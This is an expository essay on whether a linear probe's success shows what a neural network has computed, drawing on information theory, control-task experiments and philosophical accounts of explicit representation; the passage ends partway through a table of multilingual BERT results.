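# Linear readability as a criterion for what a neural network has computed

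## Probes and the question they are meant to answer

Linear readability is a criterion researchers use to decide what a neural network has computed. A fact is linearly readable if a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal activity predicts it. To test this, researchers train a second, much simpler model, called a probe, on that activity. When the probe predicts the fact correctly, they often conclude that the network has computed it. For example, they might conclude that a language model has worked out the grammar of a sentence, or that Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on move lists from the board game Othello, has worked out where the pieces stand. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers have not observed the computation itself, and since the late 2010s they have disagreed about how much a probe's success reveals about the network.

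### Layers and hidden states

A neural network transforms its input in steps called layers. An image or a piece of text enters as a list of numbers. The first layer computes many different weighted sums of those numbers, adds a constant to each, and applies a nonlinear function to each result. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The next layer does the same to the resulting list of numbers. Without the nonlinear function, all the layers together could compute only what a single layer of weighted sums and constants can. A classifier ends with a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

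A network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output, and a hidden state is the vector of $d$ activations at a given layer while the network processes an input. Language models cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have a separate hidden state for each token at each layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, uses $h_\ell^t$ for the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, and plain $h$ where neither matters. The designers of a network choose $d$ and the number of layers, but training sets the weights, so no one decides in advance what any activation will stand for. Researchers train probes because looking at the activations directly rarely helps.

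### How a probe works

A probe is a separate classifier, or a regressor if the target is a quantity, that predicts a chosen variable $z$ from a network's hidden states. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) sets out the steps of the procedure, all of which affect the results. Suppose a network judges whether a text is favourable or hostile, and a researcher wants to know whether its fifth layer carries each word's part of speech. She collects sentences in which people have labelled every word as a noun, verb and so on, runs them through the network, and records the layer-five hidden state for each word. This gives her pairs $(h, z)$ of hidden state and label. She trains the probe on most of these pairs while keeping the network's weights fixed, then measures how often it predicts the right label on the rest. She tests on held-out pairs because a flexible probe can memorise its training examples,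 and a memorised answer is little evidence about the hidden state.

A probe's score depends on the network, the data that trained the network, the probe and the labelled sentences. Belinkov uses a hypothetical score of 87.8 to show that nobody can call a score high or low without a comparison. Some researchers compare the score with that of a guesser that always picks the most common label. Others train the same probe on a network with random weights, which is a demanding comparison because even random layers pass on much that a probe can pick up. To estimate a ceiling, researchers may train a full-sized model to predict $z$ directly from the raw input.

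The simplest probe is linear:

$$p(z \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

The matrix $A$ has one row of weights for each possible label, and $b$ holds one constant per label. Each label's score is a weighted sum of the activations plus its constant, and the label with the highest score wins. A nonlinear probe puts at least one hidden layer in between. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare the linear form with this one (the constants $b_1$ and $b_2$, which they leave out for brevity, are restored here):

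$$p(z \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

In their experiments on parts of speech the probe chose among 45 labels, and its hidden layer had 1,000 units by default.

A probe with one hidden layer can detect variables that a linear probe cannot. Suppose a hidden state has two activations, $u$ and $v$, each either 0 or 1, and the target is whether exactly one of them is on. A linear probe computes a score $w_1u + w_2v + c$, which should be positive for "yes" and negative for "no". The scores for the two "yes" cases, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2c$, and so do the scores for the two "no" cases, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. No choice of weights works, because the same sum would have to be both positive and negative. A probe with two hidden units can solve the task by computing $\mathrm{ReLU}(u-v) + \mathrm{ReLU}(v-u)$, which is 1 when the activations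 differ and 0 when they match. But the hidden state held only $u$ and $v$, and the probe computed the target from them itself. Most of the trouble with strong probes comes from this ability to compute variables that the hidden state does not represent.

### Where linear probes came from

Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, trace probing to neuroscience, where researchers in the early 2000s trained classifiers to tell from brain activity what a person was looking at. Around 2015, language researchers began to do something similar with word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent words, and then with the hidden states of a translation system, to find out how much grammar the system had learned without having it built in.

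Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear classifier probe as a general tool and used it on image classifiers. They reasoned that because a classifier's last step is linear, all the earlier layers must serve to bring the data into a form that a linear classifier can handle. A linear probe at each layer would show how far that process had progressed.

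*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* starts with untrained networks. In one experiment, a 32-layer network with random weights received data whose two classes a linear classifier could separate perfectly. A probe on the raw input made almost no errors, but the error rate rose with each further layer towards the 50% expected from guessing. Random layers can also make classes easier to separate. On MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, a small untrained network reduced the probe's error from 8% at the input to 2%, and most of the gain came from the first ReLU. A variable can therefore become easier to read linearly inside a network that has learned nothing, which is a problem for treating readability as a sign of learning.

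After training, the probe's error on the MNIST network fell at nearly every layer. It also fell gradually in ResNet-50, a much larger network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest probe. Alain and Bengio also used probes to find a fault. They built a 128-layer network, deliberately too deep to train normally, and added a shortcut that carried the input straight to layer 64. The network then trained, and its overall error did not reveal the problem, but the probes showed that the layers the shortcut bypassed were doing nothing useful.

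In all of these experiments the probe predicted the label that the network was there to produce. A working digit classifier clearly computes the digit, so the only open questions were where in the network this happened and how gradually. Language researchers instead probed for grammatical categories, sentence length and the roles that words play in a sentence, none of which the network had to output. Barez and colleagues date the heyday of this work to 2016–2019 and describe its results as a rich catalogue of information present in activations. The catalogue could not establish whether the network had computed that information.

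### Information in bits

Much of the argument that followed uses the vocabulary of information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. The entropy of a variable $Z$ is the uncertainty about its value before anyone has looked at anything:

$$H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log_2 p(z)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy $H(Z \mid h)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known, and the mutual information is the difference between the two:

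$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

The mutual information between $h$ and $Z$ is the number of bits by which knowing $h$ reduces uncertainty about $Z$, for a reader who makes the best possible use of $h$ with unlimited computing power. Real probes seldom do that well, and cross-entropy measures how well they do. It is the average of $-\log_2 q$ over held-out examples, where $q$ is the probability the probe gave to the correct answer. Confident correct predictions add almost nothing to this average, while confident wrong ones add a lot. Training usually adjusts the probe's weights to minimize the same average over the training examples.

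Suppose $Z$ is a yes-or-no fact, each answer equally likely, so that $H(Z)$ is 1 bit. The hidden state has a single activation, which is high in 90% of the "yes" cases and low in 90% of the "no" cases. A high activation therefore makes "yes" 90% likely, and a low one makes "no" 90% likely. The remaining uncertainty is $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1$, about 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. An underconfident probe might identify the likelier answer correctly but always give it a probability of only 70%. Its cross-entropy would be $-0.9\log_2 0.7 - 0.1\log_2 0.3$, about 0.64 bits. Subtracting this from $H(Z)$ would give an estimate of only about 0.36 bits of mutual information.

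The mistake can only go in that direction. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, use the fact that a probe's cross-entropy equals the true conditional entropy plus a penalty, never negative, for the distance between the probe's probabilities and the correct ones. In the example the penalty is about 0.17 bits. Entropy minus cross-entropy is therefore a lower bound on mutual information:

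$$I(Z; h) \ge H(Z) - H_q(Z \mid h)$$

Here $H_q$ is the probe's cross-entropy. Apart from sampling error, a good score proves that the representation contains the information. A bad score is only weak evidence that the information is missing, because a better probe might have found more.

Alain and Bengio also began with entropy, but gave it up because no layer can contain more information about the answer, measured in bits, than the raw input does. They illustrated the problem with a photograph of a lion and a hexadecimal dump of the same file. Both contain the same information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the lion in time to run.

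### A network that adds

Suppose a network takes an image of two handwritten digits from 0 to 9 and outputs their sum. It works perfectly, identifying the digits somewhere in its early layers and adding them somewhere in its later layers. If all pairs of digits are equally common and every digit is legible, the sum has an entropy of about 4.03 bits, and the pixels determine it completely. The mutual information between the pixels and the sum is therefore also about 4.03 bits, before the network has computed anything.

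A strong enough probe can recover the sum from the pixels alone. The network itself is a function that turns pixels into sums, and a large probe with enough examples could learn the same function from scratch. It would then output the correct sum even though only the probe had done any addition. The same probe would succeed at the first layer and at the tenth, so its success cannot show where the network adds, or whether it adds at all. Ivanova and colleagues report that neuroscientists call this "decoding from the retina". A clever decoder might identify an object from the activity of the retina, but that would not make the retina the place where the brain recognises objects. Hewitt and Liang make the general point that a high score could mean either that the hidden state encodes the property or that the probe has learned the task.

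A linear probe on the pixels would do badly, because no fixed weighting of pixels turns handwriting into a number. But suppose some middle layer has one activation equal to the first digit and another equal to the second. A linear probe could read the sum at that layer by adding the two activations, even if the network does not add the digits until several layers later.

Researchers disagree about what would show that the network itself had worked out the sum. Pimentel and colleagues reject the demand for simple probes and favor whichever probe predicts most accurately. Alain and Bengio trust only linear probes, and count as information whatever a linear classifier can use immediately. Ivanova and colleagues argue that the choice of probe depends on the aim of the study and on the reader the probe is supposed to imitate, and the theory of usable information makes a similar dependence measurable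 in bits. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate the claim that a variable has become linearly readable from the claim that the network uses it. They require an intervention to support the claim about use, in which the researcher alters the hidden state and checks whether the output changes to match.

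## Explicit and implicit information

"The hidden state contains the sum" can mean several things, which the adding network helps to separate. The sum is present in the pixels and becomes linearly readable at the layer that holds the two digits, but the network computes it only some layers later. The network might still not use the result, because the adding layer could be on a side branch that doesn't affect the output.

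Claims that a variable is present in a hidden state, readable from it, computed by the network, or used by the network need different evidence. Presence depends only on how the hidden state varies with the variable. Readability also depends on the decoder used to extract it. Whether the network computed the variable depends on the steps that led to the hidden state, and whether the network uses it depends on what later layers do. Researchers usually call information explicit when a specified decoder can extract it in one simple step, and implicit when it is present but needs further processing. Because "explicit" describes the format of the information and not how it was produced, a variable can be explicit without the network having computed it, or computed without being explicit.

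Suppose the adding network receives an extra input equal to the total, and every layer passes it on unchanged. The sum is then fully explicit at every layer, as a single activation, although no layer has done any addition. A network that adds and a network that copies could arrive at the same hidden state. A probe receives only the hidden state, so any probe, weak or strong, would give the same output for both networks.

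A network can also compute a quantity that ends up only implicit in its hidden state. Suppose one layer adds the digits to get $s$, and the next multiplies $s$ by $c$, which is $+1$ if the ink is black and $-1$ if it is blue. The hidden state now holds two activations, $sc$ and $c$. If both colours are equally common for every pair of digits, neither activation is correlated with $s$, so the best linear regressor always outputs 9, the average. A probe with two hidden units recovers $s$ exactly as $\mathrm{ReLU}(sc) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-sc)$.

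Neuroscientists who train classifiers on brain recordings face the same problem. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, write that decoding reveals "the products, not the process" of brain computation. Comparing layers helps somewhat, because if a variable is unreadable at the input and readable at layer ten, the layers in between must have made it readable. But this may be a side effect of computing something else. The adding network, for example, makes the sum readable just by recognising the digits.

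### What philosophers have meant by "explicit"

In the 1980s and 1990s, cognitive scientists were divided between classicists, who held that thinking operates on sentence-like symbols in the brain, and connectionists, who modelled it with networks of simple units and weighted connections. They disagreed partly about what it takes to represent something explicitly. The classicist Jerry Fodor gave the strictest answer. According to *Mental Explicitness* (Steiner 2005), he counted information as explicit only if a symbol carries it through its own internal form, roughly as a written sentence does. He also held that a thought can cause behaviour only if its content is explicit in this sense, though he allowed that some of the brain's processing rules could be built in.

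Linear readability is much more lenient than a criterion that requires one discrete item per fact. Suppose a hidden state has two activations, $x_1 = a + 2b$ and $x_2 = a - b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two digits. Neither activation is a symbol for either digit, so the digits are not explicit under the stricter criterion. But a linear probe can read both digits perfectly, because $a = (x_1 + 2x_2)/3$ and $b = (x_1 - x_2)/3$. It can also read their sum, which is $(2x_1 + x_2)/3$.

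Daniel Dennett's 1982 essay "Styles of Mental Representation" distinguished explicit, implicit and tacit representation. As Spitzer (2016) explains in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, an explicit representation is a physical item in a system that has a meaning under some scheme of interpretation, and that the system itself can interpret and use. An implicit representation is anything that the explicit ones logically imply. A system that explicitly represents "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents "Eeyore has ears", even if the question has never come up.

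Dennett's example of tacit representation is a pocket calculator. It answers "2 + 2" with "4", but it has no stored rule that 2 + 2 = 4 and does not look anything up. Its engineers built the circuitry to behave in accordance with arithmetic. On Spitzer's reading, the circuitry tacitly represents how to add. A calculator that used a stored table of sums would have explicit entries, but it would give the same answers.

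Dennett would count the two digits in a vector of activations as explicit if later layers use those activations as digits, which a probe cannot check. He would count their sum as implicit, because it follows from the digits by arithmetic. The sum is explicit under the linear test, however, because a single weighted sum of the activations gives it. At the pixels, the sum may not even be implicit in Dennett's sense, because brightness values alone do not logically imply that a shape is a 7. That inference also needs premises about how people write, which the network has, if anywhere, in its weights. The ability to add is tacit and also lies in the weights, which a probe trained on hidden states does not examine.

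Dennett's notion of the implicit does not take effort into account, so a consequence one step away is as implicit as one a million steps away. Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, made effort the main criterion. According to Steiner, Kirsh began with what makes words on a page seem explicit. They have a definite place and a definite meaning, they keep that meaning when moved, and a reader of the language understands them without further interpretation. Kirsh thought it was a mistake to apply these properties directly to the mind, and replaced them with conditions on processing. Symbols must be easy to separate from one another and trivial to identify. An operator must be able to read them in constant time, that is, in a number of steps that does not grow with the size of the problem. What a symbol explicitly encodes then depends on the processes it sets off in constant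 time. Kirsh wrote that explicitness has "more to do with what is present in a process sense" than with structure.

Kirsh later illustrated the point with numerals. "The fifth root of 3125" is a less explicit way to write 5 than "5" is, because the reader has to work out the root. The difference nearly disappears for someone who has memorised the powers of 5, so how explicit an expression is depends on the reader.

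Kirsh's constant-time condition comes close to the reasoning behind linear probes. A weighted sum is a short computation of fixed length, so a linearly readable variable is explicit for a reader that takes weighted sums. But constant time alone does not single out linear readers. The small nonlinear probe that detects whether exactly one of two activations is on also takes a fixed number of steps, and so does the whole adding network, which performs the same amount of arithmetic on every image. Taken literally, the condition would make the sum explicit in the pixels if the reader is the network itself. Kirsh's idea works better as a scale, on which the sum is one addition away from the two digits and several layers of recognition away from the pixels.

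Clark (1992), in *The Presence of a Symbol*, drew on Kirsh and argued that code and process are inextricable, so nobody can say what a network's inner code contains without saying what processes operate on it. Clark thought explicitness should vary along two dimensions, which Steiner quotes as "ease of usability of information" and "variety of modes of use". An ordinary linear probe measures only ease. Information could be easy to use but lack variety of use if, for example, the network stored a digit along one direction when the ink is black and along another when it is blue. A separate probe for each colour would succeed, but a probe trained only on black ink might fail on blue, because a single weighted sum might not work for both. Kriegeskorte and Douglas recommend tests of this general kind for brain data, such as training a decoder while people look at pictures and testing it while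 they imagine them.

Connectionist networks store many pieces of knowledge on top of one another in the same connection weights, and Clark would call this knowledge explicit if the network can easily use it. Steiner objects that this confuses what a system could access with what it is accessing at a given moment. He also objects that some specialised parts of the mind hold information that no other part can use. Such information would fail the test of variety, even though it seems to be physically present in a definite format. The first objection matters more for probing, because probes read activations, which change with every input, and not the weights, which stay fixed. Using one word for both hides a distinction that probing depends on.

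Steiner proposes that information is explicit whenever a distinct structure has the function of carrying it. The structure may spread over many neurons and share some of them with others, but two structures that overlap completely are not distinct, and neither carries its content explicitly. This seems too strict for hidden states. In the example above, both digits use both activations, so on its face, under Steiner's rule neither would be explicit, although any later layer could tell them apart with a weighted sum. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) takes an intermediate position that suits probing better. It keeps a structural requirement but treats explicitness as a matter of degree. A linear probe does something similar in practice, because it fixes the form the information must take and gives a graded score.

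### Representation as information, as usable, and as used

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) compare how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. They ask whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether its format is usable, and whether the system actually uses it. For example, a rat looking for food in a maze has little need to know the texture of the walls. If a researcher can decode the texture linearly from the rat's brain, the information is in a usable format but isn't useful to the rat unless its goal changes, such as to climbing out.

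They arrange these considerations into three levels. At Level 1, representation as information, any state that varies with something in the world represents it. Every layer of a network therefore represents the input, and a person's heart rate represents their excitement. This is the usual sense in machine learning, and it lets researchers compare the mathematical properties of hidden states without first settling what counts as a real representation. However, a Level 1 representation can't be mistaken. If a brain area responds to both faces and electrical outlets, it correctly represents "face or outlet" at Level 1. Saying that it mistook the outlet for a face requires an assumption about what the area is for.

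At Level 2, representation as usable, the information must be relevant to a goal, in a format that some reader could use, or both. Baker and colleagues treat linear decoding as a standard Level 2 method, but it tests two assumptions together, one about which variable matters and one about which format counts as usable, so a failed probe can mean that either is wrong. One of their examples is the hypothesis that an image classifier trained only to name categories carries an object's pose in a linearly decodable form in its middle layers, but not at its input or output, even though naming the object does not require pose.

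At Level 1, a layer can keep or lose information but never add any, whereas at Level 2 it can make a variable usable that was not usable before. That is one reasonable meaning of "the network computed it". But it is still a claim about format, and the extra input that states the total would pass the readability test at every layer even if the network did not compute the total.

Level 3, representation as used, concerns whether the state affects later processing or behaviour. When someone judges which way a field of dots is drifting, many of their neurons carry information about the movement of individual dots or clusters, but perhaps only some of them influence the judgement. Researchers have changed monkeys' decisions about direction by intervening on a motion-sensitive brain area, and Level 3 requires this kind of evidence. Baker and colleagues accept that a state can be relevant and easy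 to decode yet have no effect in the system that contains it.

They insist that the higher levels are not more correct. A researcher should choose a level to suit the question. Someone who wants to reuse a trained network's hidden states for a new task needs the right information in a usable format, whether or not the original network ever used it. Someone who wants to explain why a network gave a particular answer needs Level 3. Level 3 also does not contain Level 2. For example, researchers have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain triggers snapping at prey, but they still argue about the content and format of the representations involved.

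The three levels concern what a state correlates with, what a reader could get from it and what effects it has. None of them amounts to the claim that the network computed the variable, so a researcher cannot determine by choosing a level whether Othello-GPT worked out the board or merely passed on something from which the board is easy to read.

### The retina, the encrypted file and the axioms

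The signals leaving the retina carry enough information to identify a cat, so at Level 1 the retina represents the cat. A linear reader could use almost none of this information, because the patterns for cats and dogs are, in Kriegeskorte and Douglas's phrase, "hopelessly entangled". They also point out that a linear decoder trained on one photograph of a cat and one of a dog will succeed even on signals from the retina if the test uses new recordings of the same two photographs, because it has learned only that the two images differ. To show that the category is linearly readable, the researcher has to test on other cats and dogs.

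Baker and colleagues ask whether the retina represents objects in a usable format for the person it belongs to, if not for anyone else, since that person's brain contains exactly the specialised decoder that turns retinal signals into objects. This view is consistent, but it makes "explicit" too broad a term for probing. By the same reasoning, the pixels make the sum explicit for the adding network, and any input makes explicit whatever the network will eventually get right. For "explicit" to distinguish one layer from another, the decoder has to be smaller than all the remaining layers together. A common choice is a single downstream neuron, which can take a weighted sum.

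Baker and colleagues observe that an encrypted file represents its original contents only for those who have the key and the means to use it. In a one-bit example, let the message $m$ be 0 or 1, let the key $k$ be the result of a fair coin toss, and let the encrypted bit $c$ be 1 if $m$ and $k$ differ and 0 if they match. On its own, $c$ contains no information about $m$ (their mutual information is zero), but $c$ and $k$ together determine $m$. If a hidden state holds $c$ and $k$ as activations, recovering $m$ is the exactly-one-of-two problem again, which no linear probe can solve. The hidden state contains all the information about $m$, but that information is implicit for a linear reader.

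The result changes if the same key applies to every message. If $k$ is always 0, then $m = c$, and if $k$ is always 1, then $m = 1 - c$. Both rules are linear, so the message is now explicit. A linear probe can quickly find the right rule from labelled examples, which in effect give it the key. Someone who saw only the encrypted bits, without the labels or the key, would still not know which rule to apply. A probe's success therefore shows that a reader with suitable weights could extract the variable, but not that any part of the network has those weights.

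Most real ciphers use a key much shorter than the file. Usually only one key turns a long file into sensible text, so a reader with unlimited computing power could find the contents by trying every key. The contents are therefore present in the mutual-information sense, even though nobody else can read them. However, the result of decoding also depends on the method. Lässig (2025) notes in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* that the same string of bits can decode as a JPEG image or an MP3 sound file, depending on the scheme applied. Similarly, if the key is as long as the message, the right choice of key can turn the encrypted file into any text of that length. A reader who could pick a new key for each file could get any text at all, which is one more reason to fix the probe's weights on training examples and score it on others.

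The gap between presence and readability is even wider for axioms and their theorems. Dennett would say that anyone who explicitly represents the axioms implicitly represents every theorem. On Kirsh's scale, a theorem that can be proved in one line is more explicit than Pythagoras's theorem, which Euclid reached only after 46 earlier propositions. A fixed theorem has zero entropy, so its mutual information with the axioms is zero. If we instead draw a list of axioms at random and ask whether a given statement follows from it, the list determines the answer, so the mutual information between the two is as large as it can be. Yet Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer that question correctly for every list and every statement in ordinary first-order logic.

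Whether information is explicit is a separate question from whether it was computed. Suppose one student proves a theorem and writes it at the bottom of the page, while another copies it from a textbook. The theorem is equally explicit on both pages, but only the first student worked it out. If a third student proves the theorem and writes it in a private code, it is no easier to read on that page than on a page where nobody has proved anything.

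## Why mutual information does not show that anything was computed

As the adding network showed, a strong probe can perform the computation that researchers credit to the network. The Stanford NLP Group's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* compares this to saying that a camera has learned to recognise objects because a neural network can recognise them in its photographs. To address this, around 2020 some researchers proposed using probes too weak to do much by themselves, while others proposed using the strongest probes they could train.

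### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang tried to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the 45 parts of speech used in the real task, and kept that label wherever the word appeared. "Pizza", for example, might be labelled a past-tense verb in every sentence. No network trained on ordinary text could have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word from its hidden state and memorising its label. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task, and defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

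They ran both tasks on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model that reads each sentence in both directions, with 39,832 labelled training sentences:

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, weights restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

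The 1,000-unit hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 points on real grammar and 21.6 points on nonsense. Dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training and was then the most popular way to limit a probe, left the probe's selectivity at 4.1. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units worked much better and reduced accuracy very little.

Hewitt and Liang found a different pattern on a harder task, identifying the word that each word grammatically depends on. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0%, and a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3%. The hidden-layer probe scored slightly higher, 93.0%, on the matching control task, which uses arbitrary rules. Even so, they thought that a bilinear probe might miss some information about sentence structure and that a nonlinear probe might sometimes be worth using.

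High selectivity is weaker evidence that a representation genuinely encodes a property than Barez and colleagues suggest, because a control task tests only memorisation of word labels. A probe with two hidden units can detect whether exactly one of two activations is on, but it could never memorise labels for thousands of words. It would do badly on the control task and count as highly selective, although it computes its target itself.

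Control accuracy depends on the hidden state as well as the probe. The same linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task at ELMo's first layer and 65.2% at its second, probably because word identity is harder to read from the second layer. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on randomly assigned tags, which made it look like the least selective probe compared, but other tests in the study suggested the opposite. The paper attributes this conflict to the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe.

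Researchers still use probes, with controls designed around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports on probes that predict whether patching will succeed for a hidden state from a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). Patching succeeds more often for states earlier in the chain, so a probe could do well just by working out the position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

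### Why the strongest probe gives the best estimate

Pimentel and colleagues thought the search for selective probes was a mistake. In their view, probing estimates the mutual information between the hidden state and the variable, and the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. Their argument rests on the variational lower bound on mutual information that the first section stated without proof.

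Let $p(z \mid h)$ be the true probability of a label given the hidden state, and $q(z \mid h)$ the probability that the probe assigns. The conditional entropy is the average of $-\log_2 p(z \mid h)$ over pairs of hidden state and label. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ inside the logarithm splits it in two:

$$H(Z \mid h) = -\mathbb{E}\log_2 q(z \mid h) - \mathbb{E}\log_2 \frac{p(z \mid h)}{q(z \mid h)} = H_q(Z \mid h) - \mathrm{KL}$$

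The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average penalty for using $q$ in place of $p$. It is never negative. Because the logarithm curves downwards, the average of $\log_2(q/p)$ is at most the logarithm of the average of $q/p$. That average is $\sum_z p \cdot (q/p)$, which comes to at most 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. Substituting into the definition of mutual information gives

$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H_q(Z \mid h) + \mathrm{KL} \ge H(Z) - H_q(Z \mid h)$$

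Because neither $I(Z;h)$ nor $H(Z)$ depends on the probe, a probe that achieves a lower cross-entropy than another on the same hidden states must have a smaller penalty and give a bound closer to $I(Z;h)$. Restricting the probe can only loosen the bound. A probe with no penalty would give exactly the true probabilities, which is what it means to have learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues therefore argued that Hewitt and Liang had posed a false dichotomy in asking whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task.

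Pimentel and colleagues also objected to the control tasks. Giving each word a single label removes the ambiguity that makes tagging depend on context, as with "love", which can be a noun or a verb. The best solution to a control task is a look-up table, so choosing probes by selectivity means choosing probes that memorise badly, although knowing a language involves a good deal of memorising. Hewitt and Liang had noticed that their hidden-layer probe often tagged words like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, and suspected that it was combining separate cues for "plural" and "proper noun". Pimentel and colleagues replied that the stronger probe was still more accurate overall, and so less likely to mislead. It is less likely to mislead about the amount of mutual information, but its accuracy doesn't settle whether the network or the probe combined the cues.

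Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the dichotomy by rearranging the same identity:

$$H_q(Z \mid h) = H(Z) - I(Z; h) + \mathrm{KL}$$

A probe's cross-entropy can be low because the hidden state $h$ has high mutual information with the target $Z$, which corresponds to a knowledgeable representation, or because the penalty for the probe's imperfect fit is low, which corresponds to a probe that has learned the task. However small the penalty, the cross-entropy cannot fall below $H(Z) - I(Z;h)$, so a clever probe can't make up for information that the hidden state lacks. But when a researcher compares two layers, a lower cross-entropy at one might mean that it holds more information, or only that the probe fitted it better.

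### A ceiling that the network cannot raise

If mutual information is the quantity to measure, its largest possible value is fixed before the network does anything. The data processing inequality is the theorem that, for any function $f$ of the input $X$,

$$I(Z; f(X)) \le I(Z; X)$$

$X$ determines $f(X)$, so knowing both is the same as knowing $X$ alone. Extra knowledge never raises average uncertainty, so $H(Z \mid X) = H(Z \mid X, f(X)) \le H(Z \mid f(X))$. Subtracting each side from $H(Z)$ gives $I(Z; f(X)) \le I(Z; X)$.

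In the adding network, the pixels and the output both contain all 4.03 bits of information about the sum. A full layer between them can have no more than the pixels and no less than the output, so it also has 4.03 bits. Likewise, if the input determines a variable and the network outputs it without error, every full layer in between contains all the information about that variable. Mutual information therefore cannot show which layer the variable is computed in.

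Language researchers usually probe for variables that the network does not output, such as parts of speech, and Pimentel and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers these. Let $S$ be a sentence, $T$ a grammatical label, and $\mathrm{BERT}(S)$ the hidden states that BERT, a widely studied 2018 language model, produces for the sentence. Assume that no two sentences produce the same hidden states. BERT is then injective, and some function $\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}$ turns the hidden states back into the sentence. Applying the data processing inequality once to BERT and once to this inverse gives

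$$I(T; S) \ge I(T; \mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T; \mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) = I(T; S)$$

The two ends of the inequality are equal, so everything between them is equal too. BERT's hidden states therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The proof assumes only that BERT is injective, so it works for any variable and any injective function. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that a perfect probe would reveal facts about the language and nothing about the representation. They acknowledged the view that BERT makes grammatical information easier to extract, but they knew of almost no attempt to define ease of extraction and left that to future work.

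They defended the assumption of uniqueness by noting that there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to share a vector. This is plausible but not a proof, because the same would be true of the number of sentences and vectors for a network that turned every sentence into a vector of zeros.

### Numbering every sentence

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) uses an extreme case to show how little the theorem requires: a system that replaces each sentence with its own unique integer. By the reasoning above, the integer has the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's hidden states do.

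Mutual information measures how much a code reveals about a label to a reader who already knows the true relation between every code and every label, however complicated it is. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) makes the same observation about conditional entropy, whose value does not directly depend on how hard that relation is to compute. Suppose sentences are numbered arbitrarily and "love is blind" is sentence 4,817. A reader with unlimited computing power who knows the numbering can look up the sentence and work out that "love" is a noun. A probe trained on ten thousand other numbers has no basis for labeling 4,817, because sentences 4,816 and 4,818 have nothing in common with it.

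Hewitt gives a version with logic puzzles in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*. A box receives a long logical formula and returns a serial number, a different one for each formula. The puzzle is to decide whether any way of setting the formula's variables to true or false makes the whole formula true. The serial number determines the answer, so its mutual information with the answer is as high as it can be. But the number doesn't make the answer any easier to find, and Hewitt's intuition is that such a box knows nothing about the puzzles.

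Pimentel and colleagues took the theorem as a reason to doubt probing. Hewitt and colleagues instead doubted that probing should estimate mutual information, and used V-information, which counts only the information that a stated set of functions can extract.

### Part of speech and grammar in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues tested their approach on multilingual BERT, using Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu, Turkish and Urdu. For each estimate they trained 50 nonlinear probes with different numbers of layers, sizes and other settings, and kept the one that did best on validation data. To find out what BERT's hidden states add to the word alone, they used fastText as a baseline, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. They measured the gain as the cross-entropy of a probe on the fastText vectors minus that of a probe on BERT's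 hidden states.

| Language | Training words (part of speech) | Gain, part of speech (bits) | Gain, dependency labels (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
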